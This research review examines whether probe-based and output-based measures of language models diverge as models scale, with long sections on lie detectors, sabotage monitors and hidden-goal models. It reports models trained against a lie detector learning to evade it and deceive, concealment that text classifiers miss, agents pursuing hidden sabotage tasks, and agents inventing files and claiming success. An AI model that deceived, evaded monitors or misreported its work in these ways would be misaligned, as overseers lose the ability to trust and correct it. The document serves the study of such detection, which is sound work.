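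C(N, d) = 2 × [ (N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1) ]

The derivation adds one prompt at a time. Each separable labeling of the old prompts extends to the new prompt in at least one way. Of these labelings, C(N, d−1) extend in both ways because the boundary can pass exactly through the new point, so C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1). The formula assumes a boundary through the origin and points with no special alignment. For four points in a plane, it gives 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 of the 16 labelings.

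The smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models that Manek tested have widths of 896 and 5,120. With 4,000 prompts, a probe at width 896 can separate fewer than one in 10^280 of the possible labelings. At width 5,120 there are more dimensions than prompts, so the sum includes every term and the probe can separate all 2^4000 labelings. It would reach 100% accuracy on its training data even if the researcher had assigned the labels at random.

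Held-out testing removes most of this problem. A probe trained on random labels scores about 50% on new prompts at either width, because it has no way to predict their labels. Real activations also allow fewer separable labelings than the formula suggests, since *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026) notes that special alignments among points reduce the number. But training and test prompts may still share something the probe can memorize, such as a template or a city name. A wide probe may also fit noise in a small training set and do worse on new prompts, which would understate what the larger model encodes.

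### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure memorization. They studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. Nothing about grammar helps with these tags, so a probe can learn them only by recognizing individual words. They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

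| Probe and layer | Part of speech (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Layer 1 has higher accuracy than layer 2 but lower selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognize in layer 1, which would help a probe predict the tag even if the layer doesn't represent grammar any better. The ranking of a small model and a large one could likewise reverse between the two measures.

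The random labels in a control task have to be attached to something that appears in both the training and test data. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes control tasks as assigning random labels to inputs. But if every input is unique, the probe can't predict the labels of held-out inputs, and its control accuracy is at chance however much it memorizes. For statements about cities, a useful control would give each city a random label and test the probe on new sentences about the same cities.

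### More layers to choose from

Larger models also tend to have more layers, and many studies report only the best one. With 200 tests and 200 ordinary prompts, the AUROC of an uninformative score has a standard error of about 0.029. If the layers were independent, the best of 24 would typically be 0.063 away from chance and the best of 64 would be 0.074 away. Reporting only the best layer therefore biases the result upward, but the bias grows slowly with the number of layers. Neighboring layers are similar, so there are fewer independent tries than layers.

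Noël estimates that, for Chaudhary and colleagues' models, the inflation from selecting the best layer makes up 30% of the typical reported score but has a correlation of only +0.146 with model size. Best-layer selection therefore exaggerates how much the models encode, but distorts the trend less. Choosing the layer on separate data removes the bias.

### The behavioral score can mislead as well

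Before comparing a free-form reply with the right answer, a scoring program has to find the answer in the text. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, asked 36 models to end each reply with "Final answer:" and compared a pattern-matching program with a judge model that agreed with human graders 97.5% of the time. These are the points of accuracy that pattern matching took from Qwen3 on multiple-choice questions:

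| Qwen3 | 0.6B | 4B | 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost | 20.8 | 3.2 | 7.0 | 19.3 | 23.8 |

The loss grows by 20.6 points from 4B to 32B, so any improvement smaller than that would appear as a decline. Nearly all of the 32B model's loss came from answers that the program extracted but failed to match with the key. Gemma 3 lost almost nothing on the same tasks at any size. Larger models generally made fewer formatting errors, so the bias more often exaggerates improvement with scale.

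Rigid scoring also exaggerates the effect of wording. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave science questions to four open models using 12 prompt templates. The models' rankings under different templates had an average correlation of only 0.30 when the researchers scored the probabilities of the answer options, but 0.92 when a judge model read the replies. Even the way researchers tokenize the space after "Answer:" can change accuracy by up to 11% and alter model rankings, according to *Mind the Gap* (2025).

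Sometimes the wording of a prompt changes what the models write. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) took 115 benchmark problems on which small models had beaten large ones and asked for brief answers. On the grade-school math problems, a 13.1-point lead for the small models became a 7.7-point lead for the large ones. But only 13 of the 115 problems were grade-school math, and Hakim had selected them because the large models did badly on them. Such a selection partly reflects luck, so changing the prompt would probably have narrowed the gap even if brevity had no effect.

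All-or-nothing metrics distort the shape of a trend. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) considers an answer of L tokens that is marked correct only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, accuracy is p^L. For ten tokens, accuracy rises from 0.1% to 2.8% to 34.9% as p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9. Next to a probe score that rises steadily, output accuracy seems to lag far behind and then catch up suddenly. In a hand-labeled set of claimed sudden abilities, more than 92% appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grading.

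This explanation doesn't account for every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found a tipping point in exam scores even with continuous metrics. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that models trained with different random seeds still fell into separate clusters under a continuous score.

Raising p to a power can't turn an increase into a decrease, but a threshold can. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes a thresholded score as the probability that a continuous score Z exceeds a cutoff. Suppose a small model's logit margins in favor of the right answer have mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, while a large model's have mean 1.5 and standard deviation 2. If the margins are normally distributed and an answer counts as correct when its margin is above zero, accuracy falls from 97.7% to 77.3% even though the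 average margin rises. Villuri and colleagues found a simpler case of the same problem in a small Qwen3 model, whose cutoff between YES and NO was misplaced.

Averaging scores can also hide opposing trends. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) describes some multiple-choice tests on which performance on easy and hard questions moves in opposite directions, leaving the overall score flat. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of 46 tasks. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose and fell in one research group's setup but improved steadily in another's, which used a different number of answer choices.

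### An older mismatch between internal and output measures

Researchers studying social bias ran into a similar problem years earlier. Their internal measures describe the geometry of word vectors, such as whether words for women lie closer to words about family than to words about careers. Their output measures compare an application's error rates across groups. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) compared the two kinds of measure, found no reliable relationship, and advised engineers to test applications directly.

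Later work traced part of the mismatch to the measurements. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) found that some internal metrics correlate strongly with an output benchmark and others much less. In *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), a strong correlation fell to r² = 0.025 when the internal metric used a different dataset from the output metric. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the 2020 comparison after making both metrics measure the same bias with the same words. It found moderate to high correlations in the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to, but little or no correlation in hate speech detection.

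These studies compare models and embeddings rather than model sizes, but the same error is easy to make in a scaling study. A probe for "truth" on statements about cities and a benchmark of popular misconceptions may give conflicting results because they measure different things. Matching what they measure removes some of these conflicts, but not all.

### A checklist for paired scaling studies

1. Test at least six sizes of one model family with the same training recipe. Even with six, a correlation with size must exceed 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level.
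2. Take both measures on the same items, about the same property and in the same units, such as the AUROC of the probe and the AUROC of the logit margin.
3. Use ten or more framings, apply them to both measures, and report the trend under each one.
4. Include every prompt format in both classes, and report how well a classifier does from the text alone.
5. Choose layers and cutoffs on separate data, and test on templates and topics that the probe hasn't seen.
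6. At every size, run content-free directions or a control task through the same layer selection as the real probe.
7. Score the outputs by forced choice and by a judge model that humans have checked, and report unreadable answers for each size.
8. Report a continuous score next to accuracy, and separate easy questions from hard ones.
9. Resample items and framings to get an interval for each slope. Call the trends opposite only if one interval lies wholly above zero and the other wholly below it.
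10. Fix the analysis in advance, and publish the activations and every processing step, down to the line endings.

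## Does deception become easier to read inside and harder to see outside?

Lies become easier to detect from activations as models grow, at least when the model is instructed to lie. There is much less evidence that deception becomes harder to detect from a model's outputs, and it comes mainly from one study of text classifiers that used a different task and different models. When researchers run both kinds of detector on the same models, both usually improve with model size.

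In most of these studies, the behavioral measure is how well an outside reader can tell that a model is lying from only its text or output probabilities, rather than how often the model lies.

### Arguments for wrong answers

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen 2.5 models to argue for either a right or a wrong answer to multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They then trained linear probes on the activation at the last token to tell the two kinds of argument apart. The probes performed at chance at 1.5 billion parameters and reached 70 to 80% accuracy at 7 and 14 billion. They passed 90% on a 7-billion-parameter model with extra training in reasoning.

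Larger models also follow the instruction to deceive better, which makes their labels more reliable. An evaluator model classed 66.5% of the 1.5B model's responses as deceptive, compared with 79.2% for the 14B model. If these shares refer to the arguments for wrong answers, which make up half the data, and the arguments for correct answers are all honest, a perfect detector of real deception would agree with 83% of the small model's labels and 90% of the large model's. Incorrect labels could therefore explain about 6 points of the rise, and fewer if Boxo and colleagues' filtering removed responses that didn't follow the instruction. The small model may also be unable to answer many of the questions, in which case its activations can't show that it is arguing for a wrong answer.

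Boxo and colleagues also counted how many separate directions carry the distinction. They trained a probe, removed its direction from the activations, trained another on what was left, and repeated this until accuracy fell to chance. This took about 20 rounds for the 3B model and nearly 100 for the 14B model. Deleting or monitoring a single direction would miss most of this information.

### Training with a lie detector

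Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, built DolusChat, a dataset of 65,000 conversations in which the prompt establishes the facts. In one, an internal log records that an app recommended age-inappropriate content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer reports the incident and the deceptive one denies it. Their detector is a linear probe applied to the middle layer at the end of the answer.

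They used the detector during training, in four steps:

1. Train the probe on a small set of answers with known labels.
2. Run it on the remaining answers. A simulated expert, who can recognize lies, scores the flagged answers, and a simulated cheap labeler, who prefers lies, scores the rest.
3. Turn the scores into preferences between the truthful and the deceptive answer. The truth scores 1, a missed lie 2 and a caught lie −1, so a missed lie beats the truth with probability e² / (e² + e¹) ≈ 73%, and a caught lie with probability of about 12%.
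4. Train a reward model on these preferences, then train the language model to earn high rewards while staying close to its starting point.

The training still rewards any lie that the probe misses. Cundy and Gleave found that this training could produce models that evaded the probe and deceived in over 85% of answers. It produced honest models if the probe caught enough lies or if there was a strict enough limit on how far the model could move from its starting point.

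*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) repeated the procedure on Llama 3 models from 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion. With the detector set to catch 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% of the trained Llama model's answers at 1B to 14% at 405B. At detection rates of 80% and above, the Llama trend remains significant when the 405B model is excluded. Qwen3 shows a similar but noisier decline at 90% and 99%, and no significant trend at 70% or below.

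The 99% is the share of prewritten lies that the detector was set to catch before training. If it still caught 99% of the trained model's own lies, at most 1% of answers could be undetected lies, yet the rate is 14% even for the largest model. Some of that 14% may be grading error, because the GPT-4o judge that decided which answers were deceptive agreed with a human on only 86% of a sample of 50.

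Undetected deception is also a mixture of an internal and a behavioral measure:

undetected deception = (share of answers that are lies) × (share of those lies that the detector misses)

As a hypothetical example, if a small model lied in 40% of its answers and a large one in 20%, and the detector missed 70% of the lies in both, undetected deception would fall from 28% to 14% even though the lies were no easier to detect. Something like this accounts for part of the real decline. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues found that the final rate of undetected deception depended about equally on how strongly the reward model preferred undetected lies and on how much undetected deception the language model showed before reinforcement learning, which was lower in larger models.

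The detector's own score is a cleaner internal measure. Its AUROC exceeded 0.98 for every model, which left little room for improvement, but it still tended to rise with size, more clearly in Llama than in Qwen3.

### What text classifiers miss

In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) tried to tell from text alone whether a model was concealing knowledge of a topic, such as athletes or wars. They collected short stories from the same models with and without concealment, then trained a small language model to tell the two sets apart. The stories were unrelated to the concealed topic because an auditor would not normally know which topic to ask about.

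One kind of concealment made the writing less fluent and more repetitive, and classifiers detected it reliably at every size of Qwen3 from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. A subtler kind left the writing largely intact, and in models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, classifiers detected it with at most 73% accuracy, even when trained on text from the model under test. Within Qwen3, accuracy declined as the models grew. Accuracy was no better than chance for Llama 3 70B, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5, and a larger classifier made no difference.

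Ten graduate students also struggled to identify the subtler concealment in an 8-billion-parameter model. They identified it 64% of the time, but their agreement on individual stories was barely above chance.

The collapse above 70 billion parameters is less informative than the decline within Qwen3. OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of its GPT models, so Llama 3 70B is the only one of the four models whose size we know. The failed classifiers also gave every story the same label, which can happen when the text contains no usable signal or when the classifier's training fails.

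This decline and the rising probe scores come from separate studies, and the difference in task could produce the opposite trends without any difference between activations and text. The probe studies examine the lie itself, while the stories contain no lie about the hidden topic. A larger model may be better at confining its concealment to that topic. Ashok and colleagues also didn't measure activations, so their results don't show whether a probe would have done better on their larger models.

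### Both views of the same models

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, asked 31 open models, from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, trivia questions under prompts that encouraged either honesty or lying. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They then compared four detectors:

- a probe that averages its score over the tokens of the answer;
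- a probe that reads the activation at the model's yes or no when asked whether it lied;
- a classifier that uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions;
- a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, that reads the answer and any written reasoning, but not the system prompt.

All four improved with the models' general capability, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. The full results also allow comparisons by size within a family. The scores here are balanced accuracies, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared:

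| Model | Answer probe | Follow-up probe | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.98 |

In Qwen3, all three detectors do better at 32B than at 4B, though both probes peak at 14B. In Gemma 4, the answer probe and the judge improve steadily with scale, while the follow-up probe ends lower than it started. By the follow-up probe's measure, lies in Gemma 4 become harder to detect from the model's internals and easier to detect from its behavior, which is the reverse of the expected divergence. The answer probe's trend does not conflict with the judge's.

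A badly placed threshold could have caused the fall. Cooney and colleagues set each probe's threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary chat replies, which may not suit the trivia answers. Detection rates are sensitive to such thresholds. When the team reran an earlier probe study and corrected what looked like an error in its threshold code, the share of lies caught fell from 96% to 73.2%.

Much of the judge's improvement with capability comes simply from having written reasoning to read. It scored between 0.52 and 0.60 on Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, and Llama 3.3 70B, which don't write out their reasoning before they answer, and at least 0.85 on all but one of the other models. Nobody had told the models that write out their reasoning to hide their intentions there.

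### Self-report catches up, the text monitor lags

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues compared probes with two behavioral measures in *Telling FIBS* (October 2026). They trained the probes on FIBS, a set of 163,016 transcripts labeled for statements that contradict something established earlier in the same conversation. Some probes are linear, and others combine activations from many layers and tokens.

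One test used exam questions that a model had answered the same way ten times out of ten. The researchers added a hint pointing to a different answer. If the model switched without mentioning the hint, they counted its answer as deceptive. For the behavioral measure, they used self-report. They asked the model a question such as whether it would have answered the same way without help, then compared the probability of a reply that admits the influence with that of one that denies it.

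From Qwen3.5 9B upward, both the strongest probe and self-report separated deceptive from honest answers almost perfectly. The probe did better only on Qwen3.5 2B and the two smaller Nemotron-3 models. So the gap between these internal and behavioral measures closes with size, because the output probabilities of larger models carry nearly all the information the probe finds.

The other main test was sabotage. The researchers gave AI agents an ordinary task and, in some runs, a hidden side task the user had not requested. A text monitor, the model Kimi K3, read each agent's actions but not its reasoning or its instructions. The researchers compared the probes with this monitor on three agents, using thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless steps, and the best probe beat the monitor on all three. Its lead was largest on Qwen3.5 397B, where it caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps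 taken after the sabotage began.

The probes and text monitors were much closer by AUROC. In one of the two sets of environments, the strongest probe reached 0.987 and the strongest text monitor 0.977. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, while a limit of 1% false positives tests only the strictest ones. Under that limit, a few harmless steps that look suspicious can force the monitor's threshold up and make it miss many real cases.

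The text monitors ran only on the largest model of each family, so the probes' lead over them on the 397B model doesn't show that sabotage becomes harder to see as models grow. The probes, which ran on smaller models too, scored far lower on the smallest of each family. The strongest commercial models were also at a disadvantage as monitors, because their providers blocked many of the requests.

### Lies without an instruction

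Most of the deception labels behind these results come from models that were told to argue for a wrong answer, lie about trivia or pursue a side task. A probe can succeed on these examples by detecting the instruction. Larger models represent instructions better, which would make probe scores rise with size even if deception were no easier to read.

The answer probe is especially open to this objection. Each of its training pairs is the same factual statement under an honest and a dishonest system prompt, with the end removed so that the probe can't use the statement's truth value. The two versions therefore differ reliably only in the effect of the prompt.

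Cooney and colleagues also tested their detectors on 13 models that had learned to lie during training and lied in tests without being instructed to. One, for example, assumed that the user was female but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. Median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on instructed lies to 0.52 on these models for the answer probe, and from 0.81 to 0.65 for the follow-up probe. Both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75, so the threshold caused part of the drop. The judge scored 0.82, but the researchers had selected cases in which the model's written reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

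The two probes failed for different reasons. The answer probe was still at chance when the researchers instructed an ordinary model to keep the same secret about gender, so it failed because of the kind of lie. The follow-up probe scored 0.85 on the instructed version, so the fine-tuning is the more likely cause of its failure. All 13 models had 27 billion parameters, and nobody has measured how detection of trained lying changes with size.

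Better probes recovered much of the signal. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues retested seven of these kinds of trained model and added one of their own. The probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight, and lowest, at 0.63, on a model that deliberately fails at math. Self-report had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe, so here too the output probabilities were about as informative as the activations.

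The researchers added a model with a hidden goal of promoting a fictional cloud provider. It pursues the goal only with enterprise customers but denies it to everyone. At a threshold that flags 2% of honest denials, the probe caught 94% of the false denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of the same denials to free users. The researchers suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal when talking to free users. If so, the probe is working correctly, but an auditor who questioned the model as a free user would not discover the goal.

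Political falsehoods come closest to deception that no researcher induced. Several models from Chinese developers repeat official positions on sensitive questions even when the prompt doesn't tell them to. The probes separated their false answers from their truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98 in every model except the smallest. Larger Qwen3.5 models gave fewer false answers, so their outputs became more honest with size while the probes' AUROC stayed near its ceiling. However, a judge labeled the answers based on their content, so the probes may partly detect official phrasing.

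### No single probe for every kind of lie

In February 2026, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested how far a probe carries over from one kind of deception to another. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B with many different pairs of honest and dishonest prompts, including pairs aimed at specific kinds of deception such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure. They then tested the probes on ten datasets:

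| Choice of probe | Mean AUROC over ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Default prompt pair | 0.689 |
| Best single pair, chosen on separate data | 0.721 |
| Best pair for each dataset, chosen afterward | 0.797 |

The last figure is probably too high, because the researchers tried 23 prompt pairs on each dataset and kept the best one. But the differences between datasets are too large for that selection to explain. The default probe scored 0.984 on a game in which the model must convince someone of a falsehood, and 0.374 on MASK questions about known facts. A pair of prompts about lying under pressure raised the MASK score from below chance to 0.697.

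Probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Near-perfect scores on a single dataset, like those on DolusChat, are therefore weak evidence that a probe detects something common to all deception. When Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues trained their detector on MASK and applied it to DolusChat, it had to flag more than 30% of truthful answers to catch 90% of lies in Qwen3 models.

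Using a larger model may not make probes less sensitive to their training prompts. The choice of prompt pair accounted for 70.6% of the variation in probe scores for Gemma 2 9B and 71.0% for Llama 3.3 70B. Training probes on many kinds of deception seems more promising, since the probes in *Telling FIBS* kept improving on the sabotage test as the researchers added more data from all 28 sources.

Those probes' results still depend on how researchers word the question they ask the agent before reading its activations. Rewording it changed AUROC on the sabotage test by up to 0.33 for Qwen3.5 2B, but by at most 0.06 for models with 9 billion or more parameters. Using only one wording could therefore exaggerate how much the probes improve with model size.

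## What does a divergence show about representation and behavior in larger models?

When a probe does better than a model's answers, the activations contain information that the answers don't reflect. That alone doesn't show that the model uses the information, believes it or hides it. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 narrowed down the explanation in particular cases, mostly in models of 14 billion parameters or fewer. They found gaps between probes and answers that shrink with model size or widen during training, but no clear case of the two measures trending in opposite directions.

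### Five explanations

Suppose a gap survives the checks for measurement artifacts, including the misplaced cutoff that explained most of the gap in a small Qwen3 model. At least five explanations remain, and each makes a prediction that could fail:

| Explanation | What it says | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Unused | Later layers don't draw on the information | Removing the information changes the answers |
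| Lost at the readout | The model uses the information, but its final answer scores leave it out | The answer scores predict the truth as well as the final activations do |
| Separate post-training | Fine-tuning changed what the model says but not what it represents | The base model already has the same gap |
| Withheld for a goal | The model answers falsely because that serves a goal | The gap stays the same when a false answer no longer serves the goal |
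| Correlate | The probe reads something that usually accompanies the property | The probe stays accurate when the two come apart |

Several of these can be true of one model, but some exclude each other. For example, a model that withholds the truth to serve a goal must be using the information, because it has to identify the true answer to avoid giving it.

### Testing whether a model uses what a probe reads

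A researcher fits a probe after the model has finished training, so the probe can recover a direction that no later layer uses. For example, if an activation is (2, 5) and the rest of the model triples the first number and ignores the second, a probe can recover the second number perfectly even though changing it never affects the output.

To test for use, researchers change an activation and let the model continue from there. If v is a direction of length 1, the two standard changes are

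removal: h′ = h − (v · h)v

steering: h′ = h + αv

Removal deletes the activation's component along v, and steering pushes the activation along v by an amount α. In the example, removing the second number turns (2, 5) into (2, 0), and the output is still 6. If removal changes the answers in the expected way, the model was relying on that direction. Successful steering shows only that the model responds to the direction. Both tests need a comparison with random directions, because any large enough change disturbs a model.

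A model's choice of output language passes both tests. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), adding a language direction at layer 18 of a Qwen model switched its output from English to 99.4% Chinese characters, while adding a random vector of the same size produced 2.7%. Removing the direction at layer 24 cut the Chinese share of a Chinese reply from 89.0% to 17.6%. Removing it in early and middle layers had almost no effect, so a researcher who tested only those layers would have wrongly concluded that the model didn't use the direction.

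Removal can also fail because a model holds the same information in several places. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) studied three kinds of sycophancy in Gemma 2: agreeing out of warmth, flattering for approval, and giving way to avoid conflict. The model responded to 948 situations, each presented with a system prompt for each kind and with a neutral prompt. A judge that read only the replies identified the kind 57.8% of the time, while linear probes separated the kinds perfectly from layer 14 onward.

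The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because different system prompts alone can make activations differ. Probes still reached 96.7% when the pressure came only from the situation, though the wording of the situation could then reveal the kind of sycophancy. When Jain and colleagues injected eight directions into neutral runs, they reproduced 98% of the behavioral shift for flattery, 86% for warmth and 40% for conflict avoidance. Removing the same directions from sycophantic runs had less than 7% of the effect of zeroing the whole layer. The directions are therefore enough to induce a kind of sycophancy, but the model can still show it without them.

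Failed steering is also ambiguous, because the researcher may have picked a poor direction. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which gave Llama 3.1 8B conflicting instructions, the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised the rate of the target behavior only from 13.2% to 15.6%. An average of four probes, each trained on one type of conflict, raised it to 53.0%. A likely reason is that ordinary probes give weight to directions that predict the label but barely affect the output. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026), restricting probes to directions with large effects on later layers lowered their median accuracy only from 93.8% to 90.4%, but improved steering by a median of 17% in Llama and 118% in Gemma.

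### Geometric relations that models encode but don't report

In *Decodable but Not Actionable*, Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026) gave eight models engineering sketches written as lists of shapes and coordinates. A linear probe had to identify the relation between two shapes, such as parallel or tangent, from eight options. The model then chose from the same options, and the researchers counted the label with the highest first-token score as its answer. They scored both the probe and the model with macro-F1, which weights all eight relations equally and penalizes missed cases and false positives. Random guessing scores 0.125.

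| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.683 | 0.699 | 0.691 | 0.709 |
| Output | 0.095 | 0.072 | 0.089 | 0.257 |
| Gap | 0.588 | 0.628 | 0.602 | 0.451 |

From the smallest model to the largest, both measures improved and the gap between them narrowed, but it was still at least 0.38 in every model tested. Preferences for particular labels explain part of the gap, since Mistral 7B answered "Coincident" 99.8% of the time. Correcting for these preferences still left gaps of 0.345 to 0.562.

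It is less clear whether the models had computed the relations. Probes on networks with random weights scored 0.475 to 0.546, and a nonlinear classifier given only the coordinates reached about 0.70. The answer can therefore be recovered from the prompt, and the probe probably computes part of it. Pretraining added about 0.2 to the probe's score.

The description "unused" fits these models fairly well. Steering from "no constraint" toward "parallel" changed at most 7% of answers to "parallel", no more than random directions did. Liang and colleagues also corrupted one shape's activations and then restored the originals at the probe's layer, which recovered 44 to 58% of the probe's altered predictions. But this test measured the effect on the probe, not on the model's answers.

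Fine-tuning three of the models on only 400 labeled pairs raised their output scores from 0.089–0.141 to 0.637–0.699, slightly above the scores of probes trained on the same pairs. Fine-tuning may have taught the models the relations, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge, rather than connecting existing knowledge to the output.

### Is the information lost at the last step?

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, by Manas Ravulapalli and Samrath Chadha, tests the readout explanation directly. The model is given a list of pairs, such as "lock: balance" and "mutex: queue", followed by distracting text, and has to recall one pair. A probe often finds the right item when the model outputs the wrong one, which seems to show that the last step discards it.

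A wrong answer doesn't show that information was lost at the readout, because the right answer can still be recoverable from the model's scores, as it was in the small Qwen3 model. The researchers therefore trained one decoder on the final activations and another on the scores of the 25 candidate answers, and compared them on 193 questions that Pythia-1.4B got wrong at the end of its training. The difference in log loss was −0.007, slightly in favor of the scores, with a 95% interval from −0.179 to 0.162. The comparison showed no sign of information lost at the readout, but with only 20 training examples per class, it could have missed a modest loss of information. In a separate test on six models that tracked a variable through Python programs, the probe never did better than the model's own scores.

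The gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's widened during training. In the paper's second implementation, probe accuracy rose from 0.261 to 0.972, while the model's accuracy ended at 0.610. Steering also seemed to become more effective. Pushing the activation from the model's answer toward the probe's answer corrected 1.9% of errors early in training and 66.8% at the end.

That could mean the model gradually learned to use the information, but the probe was also getting better at choosing the target. At step 8,000, pushing toward the correct answer already repaired 239 of 298 errors, while pushing toward the probe's answer repaired 56. The two pushes are identical whenever the probe is right, so the probe must have been wrong on at least 183 of those errors.

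Ravulapalli and Chadha also followed models through post-training. In OLMo-2 7B, training on example answers improved both measures, cutting errors from 194 to 58 per 400 and raising probe accuracy from 0.787 to 0.953. In an Olmo 3 7B model trained with rewards for code, recall fell from 0.590 to 0.510. The score of a probe refitted at each step showed no trend in one analysis and fell from 0.864 to 0.792 in another. These results weakly support the idea that post-training changes output separately from internal representation. The score of a probe fitted once, before the code training, fell further, to 0.714, so an outdated probe would have exaggerated the loss of information.

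### Separate directions for knowledge and answers

Park and colleagues fitted two probes to the same activations, one to predict the correct option and the other the option the model would choose. Each probe's weights define a subspace, a small set of directions. The average angle between the two subspaces was 60 to 80 degrees in the middle layers and nearly 90 degrees in the later layers, about the same as between random subspaces. Across eight benchmarks, larger angles correlated with larger gaps in Llama 3.1 8B (a rank correlation of 0.976). In Qwen2.5 7B the correlation was 0.619 and not statistically significant.

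They then made the smallest change to the activation that gives the answer probe the same scores as the knowledge probe. With one direction of length 1 for each, k for knowledge and a for answers, the change is

h′ = h + (k · h − a · h)a

If a = (1, 0), k = (0, 1) and h = (−2, 3), the answer score is −2 and the knowledge score is 3. The new activation is (3, 3), so both scores are 3.

On TruthfulQA, this raised Llama's accuracy from 56.7% to 73.5%, close to the knowledge probe's 76.3%. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.4% for Qwen3 4B and from 71.6% to 77.7% for Qwen3 14B. Unmodified Qwen3 chose the same option as the knowledge probe on 60% of questions at 4B and 76% at 14B, which fits the narrowing gap already seen in these models.

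The improvement shows that the answer direction affects the model's output. It doesn't show whether the model ever uses the knowledge direction, because the knowledge probe was trained on labeled answers and the method copies its prediction into the activation. Copying in a person's answers would presumably work as well.

### Reading an agent's state before it lies

In *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (October 2026), Li, Guo and colleagues looked for signs of deception before it occurred. They gave tasks with a broken tool or a missing file to agents running on Qwen3-14B, without instructing them to deceive. An honest agent reports the problem, while a deceptive one might invent the file and claim success. The researchers found the first step in each run that revealed whether the agent would be honest or deceptive, and gave their detector only activations from before that step.

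The detector had an AUROC of 0.894 on 500 test runs, half of them deceptive. Leaving out the last seven of the earlier steps made no real difference (0.904). The average AUROC rose from 0.512 after the first step of a run to 0.800 after the first ten, so the signal builds up as the agent works.

When the detector flagged a run, the researchers steered the agent toward the average activations of honest runs. Of the 216 flagged runs that would have been deceptive, 121 (56%) became honest, but 13 of the 48 that would have been honest became deceptive. Some of the changes may therefore come from disturbing the agent rather than making it more honest, and the main results include no steering in random directions for comparison.

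The experiment makes it less plausible that this signal is unused, but it doesn't show that the agents pursued a goal. Li and colleagues say that their labels describe behavior, not intent. An early signal might reflect a habit of pressing on after a failure, which later leads the agent to make something up. The study used only one model, so it can't show how the signal changes with model size.

### When is an internal state a belief?

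Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but a language model gains nothing from winning a bet. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) therefore propose looking inside the model. They count an internal state as belief-like to the extent that it meets four conditions: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

Accuracy means that the state is mostly right about things the model should know. Accuracy can't show that the state tracks truth rather than a correlate of truth, because on any usable test set "true" largely coincides with properties such as "true and easy to check online". Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier retested probes that scored over 80% on common facts, and accuracy fell to between 40 and 60% when they added sentences containing "not".

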